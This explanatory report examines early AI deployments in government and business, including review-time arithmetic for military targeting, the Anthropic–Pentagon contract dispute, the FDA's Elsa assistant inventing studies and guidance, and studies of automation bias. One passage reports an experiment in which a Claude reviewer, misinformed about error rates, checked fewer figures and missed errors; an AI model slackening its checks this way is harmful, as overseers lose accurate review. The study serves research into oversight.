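The inquiry's investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

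### How many minutes each target gets

Another argument against systems like Maven applies even if the software makes no errors. If a system lets planners produce targets much faster and the number of people checking them stays the same, each target gets less attention.

Suppose *R* reviewers are on duty at any time of day or night, and each spends a share *f* of the shift checking targets. If the force strikes *T* targets a day and *k* people must check each one, then each check can last

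1,440 × *R* × *f* / (*T* × *k*) minutes,

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The table assumes that reviewers spend half their time on checks. The staffing levels are invented, because the Pentagon has not published the real ones.

| Reviewers on duty | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day, two checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | under 4 minutes |
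| 20 | 144 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 360 minutes | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |

The effects of higher volume and weaker review multiply, as with Amazon's code changes. Suppose 1% of target files are dangerously out of date. At 100 targets a day, with unhurried reviewers who catch 90% of the bad files, the force strikes a wrong site about once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, with hurried reviewers who catch half, it strikes five wrong sites a day, which is fifty times the earlier rate.

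A large military could avoid this by assigning more people. If comparing old and new satellite images takes 30 minutes per site, 1,000 comparisons need about 42 reviewers on duty at a time, or 125 over three shifts, which is a modest number for the US armed forces. A shortage of review time on that scale would therefore result from a staffing decision, and Bloomberg's sources listed staff cuts among the causes at Minab.

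The argument also fits Minab less well than it first appears. A naval base does not move, so analysts could have checked the site months before the war. The database entry had been wrong for about a decade, and more time would not have helped a reviewer who consulted only that entry. As Semafor notes, people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. Review time matters most when reviewers have a second source to consult and enough independence to resist automation bias.

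Software could provide some of that second source. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Such a check adds protection only if its data come from outside the database under review.

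### The dispute over contract terms

The best evidence on the Pentagon's break with Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

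Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. This was in effect a warning against premature deployment. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the concerns "understandable" when the two men met, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its forces use what they buy, but whether a model is good enough for the job is a separate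 question.

The dates below come from Lin's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out |
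| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
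| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then shifted its concern to future versions, which Anthropic might secretly alter before delivery. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

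The appeals court accepted the worry about future versions. It reasoned that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber" and needs new ones, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes through training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two rulings can coexist because they apply different laws. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an adversary, whereas the appeals court read the law in its own case to cover manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the second law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

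Any company that trains models could alter the next version, so changing suppliers does not remove this risk. The Pentagon can reasonably expect fewer restrictions from a company that has accepted its terms, but it still has to test each new model, as it already did with Claude.

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the Pentagon kept removing it while the cases continued.

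### Seven months to replace one model

The 180 days ended on 1 September. Nine days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal therefore took about seven months and finished roughly a month late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

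The Pentagon had to find replacements for Claude while fighting a war. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April generals were calling small AI companies that specialise in defence. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

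Contractors had to act too, because many had built Claude into products they sold to the government. Their trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that contracts had been cancelled and "workflows thrown into disarray". One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

Some civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within hours or days of Trump's order. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no ready list of the work that relied on Claude. The VA suspended its access the next day.

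Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men have reasons to play down any trouble, and neither offered error rates from before and after the switch. Without those figures, a drop in the quality of intelligence summaries could easily have gone unnoticed.

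Michael conceded one mistake, which he said was unrelated to the quarrel. The Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", he said, and would have been stuck if that model had fallen behind its rivals. His remedy is to use several. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini on its general-purpose AI portal. Having several models protects the Pentagon if it loses one supplier, but a wrong entry in a database that the models share could still affect all of them.

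The Pentagon also lost its supplier under fairly easy conditions. Claude kept running on its systems during the phase-out, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. A company that uses a model only through the supplier's online service could lose access overnight.

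## Why organisations deployed early and which safeguards were missing

No organisation in the seven cases is known to have measured how often AI would get a task wrong before relying on it for that task. The cases otherwise differ a good deal. The table compares them. Where a case involved several organisations, it uses the best-documented example.

| Organisation and task | Who was harmed | Error rate known beforehand? | Who checked | Could anyone undo the action? | What changed afterwards |
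|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH: choosing grants to cancel | Grant recipients | No | DOGE staff who had not read the applications | Partly, after almost 15 months | A court barred the cancellations, and the government appealed |
| VA hospitals: drafting patient notes | Nobody, as far as records show | No | The clinician using the chatbot | Yes for a note, often not for a treatment | The VA promised tests and monitoring by April 2027 |
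| New York City: explaining rules to businesses | An unknown number of users and their workers | No sign of it | Only the user | Often not, once a user had acted | The city closed the chatbot after more than two years |
| Deloitte: completing citations in a government report | The department and the scholars Deloitte miscited | No sign of it | Deloitte's staff, then officials who looked at links and page numbers | Yes | Deloitte corrected the report and repaid part of its fee |
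| Commonwealth Bank: answering simple calls | 45 staff facing redundancy | No, and the bank misjudged the remaining work | Managers, whose figures the union disputed | Mostly, within a month | The bank apologised and withdrew the cuts |
| Amazon: repairing a live service | AWS customers in one region | Not published | One engineer at most | Only by 13 hours of repairs | AWS required peer review for production access |
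| US military: choosing targets in Iran | More than 150 people killed in Minab | Not published | Officers relying on outdated data | No | Central Command tightened its procedures |

The bank's bot may not have used a language model, and no public evidence shows that one caused the strike on the school.

In most of these cases somebody was supposed to check the output, so human review alone does not distinguish the harmless deployments from the harmful ones. The checkers often lacked reliable information to check the output against. Officials tested Deloitte's links but not whether the books it cited existed, and the officers in the Minab case relied on an outdated database entry. A VA clinician who had just seen the patient was much better placed to catch errors.

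Organisations corrected failures fastest when they were directly affected. Amazon noticed at once that its service was down, the bank was paying for overtime, and Deloitte had an angry client. All three acted within weeks. New York's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors, which did the city little harm but may have seriously harmed users. Outsiders also had to uncover most of the less visible failures. An academic found the invented books in Deloitte's report, inspectors found the gaps at the VA, and a lawsuit revealed how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

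### Elsa, a launch ahead of readiness

In a well-documented case, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, put a tool into service before it was ready. In May 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, declared a pilot with scientific reviewers a success and ordered every centre in the agency to start deploying generative AI immediately. The FDA (2025) promised that by 30 June all of them would share one system connected to the agency's internal data. As evidence, it quoted an official as saying that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The FDA did not the show accuracy of the results with this quote, and the time given may not include checking them, which would reduce the saving.

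The FDA launched its assistant, Elsa, on 2 June, four weeks early. It said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify priorities for inspection. But sources told Stat News that the announcement had surprised Elsa's own team, according to Jeffrey's *FDA claims victory with "Elsa" AI tool launch*. Makary replied that Elsa would improve with feedback and be different in six months.

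Elsa did some jobs well from the start. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a reviewer who uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and found only two minor mistakes. But when officials asked who ran the agency, Elsa named a former commissioner because its underlying model, Claude, had no information from after April 2024.

The difference between working from documents and working from memory also explains a confusing statement by Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer. He told a conference in June that Elsa "can't hallucinate", according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025), then clarified that he meant only when staff used it with document libraries and it had to cite them. Otherwise, he said, it could hallucinate like any other model. Even the narrower claim was too strong, because a model can cite a real document and still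 misstate its contents, as the legal research tools did.

In July CNN reported on interviews with six current and former employees. Gizmodo reports that three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, and three said it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software* had stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies because it invented official FDA guidance. One invention was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer also said Elsa had no access to agency files, although the FDA had promised that connection by the end of June.

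The health department replied that Elsa had markedly improved efficiency and that the FDA's earlier in-house models had been a "failure". It added that anyone familiar with language models knows they hallucinate, so the FDA had provided guardrails, disclaimers and training. Walsh had pointed out that several people review anything the agency sends out. These defences are reasonable, and none of the reporting traced a wrong decision about a drug to Elsa. Staff caught the invented guidance, though they spent time searching for it. But the FDA gave Elsa to everyone before connecting it to the files that would have made its answers easier to trust.

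On 6 May 2026, about ten months after the original deadline, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and said it had begun linking Elsa to a new platform combining more than 40 data sources and systems, so that staff would not have to upload documents by hand. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA had meanwhile replaced Claude with Google's Gemini. An error rate measured on the first version would therefore no longer have applied.

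Use has grown. Kennedy told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, and an FDA official said the tools had made handling public records requests about 85% more efficient. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) reports both figures and notes that it remains unclear to what extent Elsa may invent citations. The FDA gave no error rate when it announced the rollout, the launch or version 4.0.

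By July 2026 Makary and Walsh had both left the FDA. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulation, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide effort (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

### The pressures to deploy

Orders from leaders are the best-documented pressure to deploy early. Makary publicly set a launch date for Elsa but no accuracy requirement. An executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, the White House told them in an April 2025 memo to speed up adoption, and Amazon set its developers a usage target. Leaders can check a launch date or a usage figure immediately, whereas an error rate takes time to measure and may be disappointing. A team with a deadline will naturally put off measuring it.

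Staff cuts are at best a partial explanation for the decision to deploy. Elsa's launch followed sweeping cuts, as pharmaphorum's *Amid staff cuts, FDA looks to AI to 'optimise' reviews* points out. Athni puts the number of FDA employees dismissed in April 2025 at about 3,500, some of whom the agency soon rehired. But the FDA had started testing in January, so the April cuts cannot have been the reason for starting the project. They may have made the tool more urgent, and they certainly left fewer people to check it. The agency was still short of staff in November 2026, with more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

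Fear of falling behind is harder to prove because it is a motive. Makary came close to stating it when he said of AI that "we cannot afford to keep talking", and a year later he praised Elsa 4.0 for making the FDA a leader again. Officials may say such things in a press release whatever their real reasons, but an agency that wants to be first has little incentive to test for another three months.

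Vendors' claims seem to have mattered less in these cases than one might expect. The FDA's own AI chief said that Elsa couldn't hallucinate, New York's technology office overstated its chatbot's accuracy, and the VA's leaders compared chatbots to search engines. Anthropic, by contrast, warned the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for one of the uses the Pentagon wanted. But sales pitches rarely become public, so their influence may be larger than public records show. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* finds that governments without technical staff struggle to judge what vendors offer. It cites a 2024 union study of 2,000 Australian public servants, 92% of whom said they had received no training in using AI.

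A successful pilot can also mislead an organisation that did test its tool. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of answers wrong when staff upload the relevant document and 20% wrong when they rely on its memory. If staff upload a document for a share *s* of their questions, the overall error rate is

2% × *s* + 20% × (1 − *s*).

In a pilot with well-trained reviewers, *s* might be 90%, which gives an error rate of 3.8%. After a rollout to everyone, *s* might fall to 50%, which raises the error rate to 11% even though the tool has not changed. An organisation can foresee this rise by measuring errors separately for each kind of use and tracking how the mix changes. Few governments seem to learn this systematically from their pilots. The OECD cites a British parliamentary committee, which found in 2025 that the government had "no systematic mechanism" for bringing together the lessons from its pilots.

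The same OECD review contains the best evidence that governments do not generally rush. It lists risk aversion among the main barriers to AI, and finds that 58% of nearly 1,500 uses in a European database were still planned, in development or in pilots. However, most of the government AI it reviewed was older technology, and an inventory of projects misses many of the ways employees use a general chatbot. A government can be slow to approve an AI system for assessing benefits while letting thousands of staff paste documents into a chatbot.

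### Why projects continue when the tool does not work

Pressure to launch does not explain why organisations persist with a tool after it has disappointed them. Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto studied this in Finland and published their findings in *Big Data & Society* in 2026. They observed the development of a language model tool that was meant to help claims specialists, the officials who decide on welfare benefits, find their way through scattered and constantly changing guidance. The research was ethnographic, meaning that they followed the people involved at work, and the fieldwork lasted nearly a year and a half, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*.

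The tool never became as accurate, precise or consistent as its developers had promised, but the project continued. The researchers identified nine justifications that kept it going. Five concerned the tool: that it would make work more efficient, save money, improve employees' well-being and treat citizens more fairly, and that people wanted it. The other four concerned the way of working and presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good in themselves. In their summary of the study, *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) argue that efficiency, well-being and fairness were especially persuasive together. An objection to one did not refute the others, and few people in a Nordic welfare state want to argue against fairness or less stressful work.

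As the tool kept falling short, the team shifted responsibility for making it work from the tool to its users. The team now said that staff needed better prompts and more training, that documents were in the wrong format, or that the organisation lacked "AI readiness". It treated each setback as a lesson and expected newer models to solve the remaining problems, but this expectation proved wrong several times.

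Some of these explanations may have been correct. Asgari and colleagues, for example, found that the prompt greatly affected the number of errors in medical notes. A fair test would give the tool to trained staff with tidy documents. If the tool still failed, the organisation could stop blaming its users. The organisation would also need to decide before the test what result would end the project, because afterwards it could call almost any result a lesson.

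The study covers a single project, so it cannot show how common this pattern is. It also gives stronger evidence of wasted effort than of harm to claimants, since the tool was going through successive rounds of testing. But organisations shifted responsibility in similar ways for systems already in use. The health department answered reports of Elsa's fabrications by pointing to disclaimers and training, New York told users to check the answers, and Amazon blamed "user error" for its outage.

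A much larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), examines responses to AI incidents. It collected 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract the responses that the articles described. It was able to classify 6,893 entries. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover all the responses, so the study added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, included at least one response from the new categories.

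That figure combines denials with lawsuits, compensation and withdrawn products, so it doesn't measure how often organisations deny a problem. The researchers also didn't check whether organisations made the changes they promised or whether those changes worked. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on research into industrial accidents to argue that denial is dangerous because it can keep regulators, courts and the public from getting the information they need to correct a fault. For example, the White House blamed "formatting issues" for the MAHA report's false sources without explaining how they got there. But some denials are justified, as when Amazon disputed details that the Financial Times then corrected. A count based on news articles may not separate such denials from evasive ones.

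### Robodebt, a failure without a language model

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused great harm using only arithmetic. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to claim back supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. The court case that Deloitte misquoted challenged one of these debts.

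The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly earnings evenly over the year. Consider someone who earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the next six. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, but a typical kind), the apparent overpayment is

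13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850.

The person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income varies.

Much of the Robodebt scheme's history resembles the language model cases, so political pressure, missing checks and a refusal to stop are not peculiar to AI. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme began as a budget measure, and the government piloted it before expanding it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The government also persisted long after the problems were known. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community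 Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Robodebt made more uniform errors than a language model does. It followed fixed business rules, and the commission called it "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Two people with identical records got the same wrong debt, so a lawyer who showed that the method was invalid for one had a strong argument for everyone else. Finding one of a language model's errors does not necessarily reveal the next. However, a model can read a letter explaining that a claimant lost a job in January, which Robodebt's rules could not take into account. A well-tested model with a person making the decision might have caught some of the false debts.

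Fluent output also makes language model errors harder to notice. A Robodebt claimant who had kept their payslips could check the figures against them, though payslips from years earlier were often hard to find. Elsa's invented guidance read like real guidance, so even specialists had to search for it to be sure it did not exist.

A general-purpose model also does many jobs, each with its own error rate. The commission could examine one method of calculating debts, but FDA staff use Elsa to summarise side effects, compare drug labels and write code. Accuracy at comparing labels is little evidence of accuracy at summarising side effects. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the watchdog for the Small Business Administration, which supports small firms in the US, called for an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better classification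 of high-impact uses. Uses are difficult to classify if employees can find new ones for the chatbot at any time.

Robodebt needed a budget decision before it could start, and a new computer system normally needs a contract. Both steps give lawyers and auditors a chance to object, even if the government ignores them, as it did for years with Robodebt. Staff can put an existing chatbot to a new use without either step, as Fox did to screen humanities grants and VA clinicians did with their shared prompts. To get the same chance for review, an agency would have to require approval for each consequential new use of a model, including models it has already bought.

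## How weak points build up in staff, checking and supply

An organisation can become more fragile as its model improves, because people change how they work. Reviewers who seldom find a mistake read faster, managers send them more documents, and the staff who once did the job by hand leave or fall out of practice. These changes cause little trouble until the model fails, becomes unavailable or gets expensive.

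### When a better model lets more errors through

The escaped-error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and still get past the reviewers. If the model gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the escaped-error rate is

*p* × (1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical office, a model drafts 1,000 documents a month and gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so 10 wrong documents go out. The office then switches to a model that gets 2% wrong. Its reviewers get used to good drafts and catch only 40% of the errors, so 12 wrong documents go out. If the office increases its output to 10,000 documents a month, 120 wrong documents go out.

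| Situation | Documents | Model error rate | Errors caught | Escaped errors | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, careful review | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Better model, equally careful review | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Better model, relaxed review | 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 12 | 1.2% |
| The same with more documents | 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 120 | 1.2% |
| Excellent model, no review | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 10 | 0.1% |

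The escaped-error rate rises only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks. Here the model's error rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but the share that reviewers missed rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%. If they had still caught more than half, the escaped-error rate would have fallen. Once a model gets fewer than 1% of documents wrong, the rate is lower than at the start even without review. The 9,000 additional documents presumably help somebody, but whoever handles complaints now has twelve times as many errors to put right.

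Reviewers may have good reason to check less as drafts improve. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a reviewer should spend on each draft when checking takes time and missed errors waste it later. In the paper's model, a sensible reviewer reduces checking by just enough to keep the escaped-error rate constant. A better language model then makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below the point where checking is worth the time. That threshold is the average time it takes to find an error divided by the extra time lost if the error escapes. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 if it escapes, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

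If the threshold in the hypothetical office is 1%, an ideal reviewer catches 90% of the first model's errors and half of the second's. A reviewer who believes that the second model gets 1.7% of documents wrong, when the true figure is 2%, catches only 40% of its errors. This small misjudgement is enough to make the rate of escaped errors rise from the first model to the second instead of staying constant. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result with different mathematics. A better AI always improves the joint work of person and machine if the person judges the AI correctly, but over some range it can make that work worse if the person overrates it.

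Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the original figures. In one set of 40 briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model caught every wrong figure. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% claim as unverified only lowered that to 17.5%.

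Organizations can counter automation bias by measuring the model's error rate on the task and telling reviewers what it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies. Lijo's result supports the idea for automated reviewers, but his reviewer's prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, and few human reviewers are told these costs.

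### Do people miss a good model's errors?

The hypothetical catch rate of 40% is within the range that experiments have found. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

Those two figures suggest why reviewers might become less critical of a better model. Suppose reviewers with the same catch and false-alarm rates check 1,000 outputs. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewers raise 134 objections, and 44 are right. If 2% are wrong, they raise about 107 objections, and about nine are right. Reviewers who are repeatedly told that their objections were mistaken will probably raise fewer, including fewer correct ones.

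Several studies of doctors have measured automation bias more directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

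But physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when a citation seemed to support it. In cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the model, so the second group of cases may have involved harder questions. Still, organisations often add citations to make a model's output easier to check, and these results suggest that a citation can also lead people to stop checking.

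Automation bias looks larger or smaller depending on which decisions researchers include in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 23 correct answers that physicians abandoned in Chanda and colleagues' study are 3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong. The escaped-error rate depends on how people behave when the model is wrong, so the 35% figure is more relevant.

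Training does not fully protect staff from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which gave one group sound advice and the other advice with deliberate errors. The group given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

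A run of correct answers may make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The software was imaginary and produced no text, so the study is evidence about trust in machines generally, not language models in particular.

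Other evidence is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four used experts doing work that suited their field. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where software could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's material from those of doctors who had not. The doctors therefore do not seem to have copied the material, but the trial did not test whether they would have noticed an error in it.

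Most of these experiments show that people miss errors, but not that they miss a larger share as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) does cite older research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Incentives are also a problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the model improves. A careful reviewer can raise accuracy by up to ten percentage points when the model gets 10% of documents wrong, but by at most a tenth of a point when it gets 0.1% wrong, so a manager can then hardly tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

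### More output than people can read

It is hard to produce ten times as much work and still review all of it fully. As Lijo points out, OpenAI's own paper found that GPT-5 made the professional tasks in its GDPval test only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures. In its announcement, OpenAI said its leading models could complete these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, review time alone would limit the gain to 3.6 times. So an office that goes from 1,000 documents to 10,000 without hiring has almost certainly cut the time it spends checking each one.

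Programming has the same gap between fast drafts and finished work. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, and overestimated their speed-up by about 40 percentage points. Lijo's reanalysis of the trial's 246 tasks found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. The trial does not show how much of the extra time went on review, and today's coding agents are far better than the tools used then. But more than two months after the fast port of Bun, many code changes submitted by the project's bot were still awaiting a decision.

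A tool that saves time may still not be worth using if its errors take too long to fix. In an older experiment, management consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompts took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in the error rate (11.5 / 0.245) to show that the model was worth using only if somebody could correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. A manager can do the same calculation for any tool after auditing work done with and without it.

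One countermeasure is to limit a model's output to what people can process. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that this limit is still needed when a model becomes more accurate, because accuracy reduces only the work of judging each output. Somebody still has to answer the letters or make the payments that follow from accepted outputs. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, not from an organisation that has tried such a limit.

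Other models can do some of the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Automated checkers may therefore be least useful for catching omissions, such as a missing allergy in a patient's notes. Litvak did not count false alarms, and if there are many, people will lose the time they saved to dismissing them.

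### Losing the skill to work without the model

Reviewers, and anyone who has to take over during an outage, need some of the same skills as the people who used to do the work. The best-known measurement of how such skills change after software is introduced comes from colonoscopy, not language models. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting precancerous growths. In examinations done without the software, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

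*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a theory of why a better model might do more damage. It assumes that staff learn when they deal actively with a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill when they let the AI handle a case. If *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* the skill gained from each failure and *γ* the skill lost on each case left to the AI, the share of cases that staff must work on actively to keep their skill is

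*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

Suppose staff learn ten times as much from a failure as they lose by handling one case passively. To maintain their skills, they would have to work actively on 50% of cases if the model fails 10% of the time, and on 83% if it fails 2% of the time. Working actively on 83% of cases would cancel most of the benefit of having the model.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. If they also learn from checking correct outputs, the theory still implies that a better model requires more active work, unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. But the difference can be tiny. If people learn half as much from a correct output, the required shares in the example are about 15% and 16%. An office could meet either requirement by having each person do roughly one case in six from start to finish.

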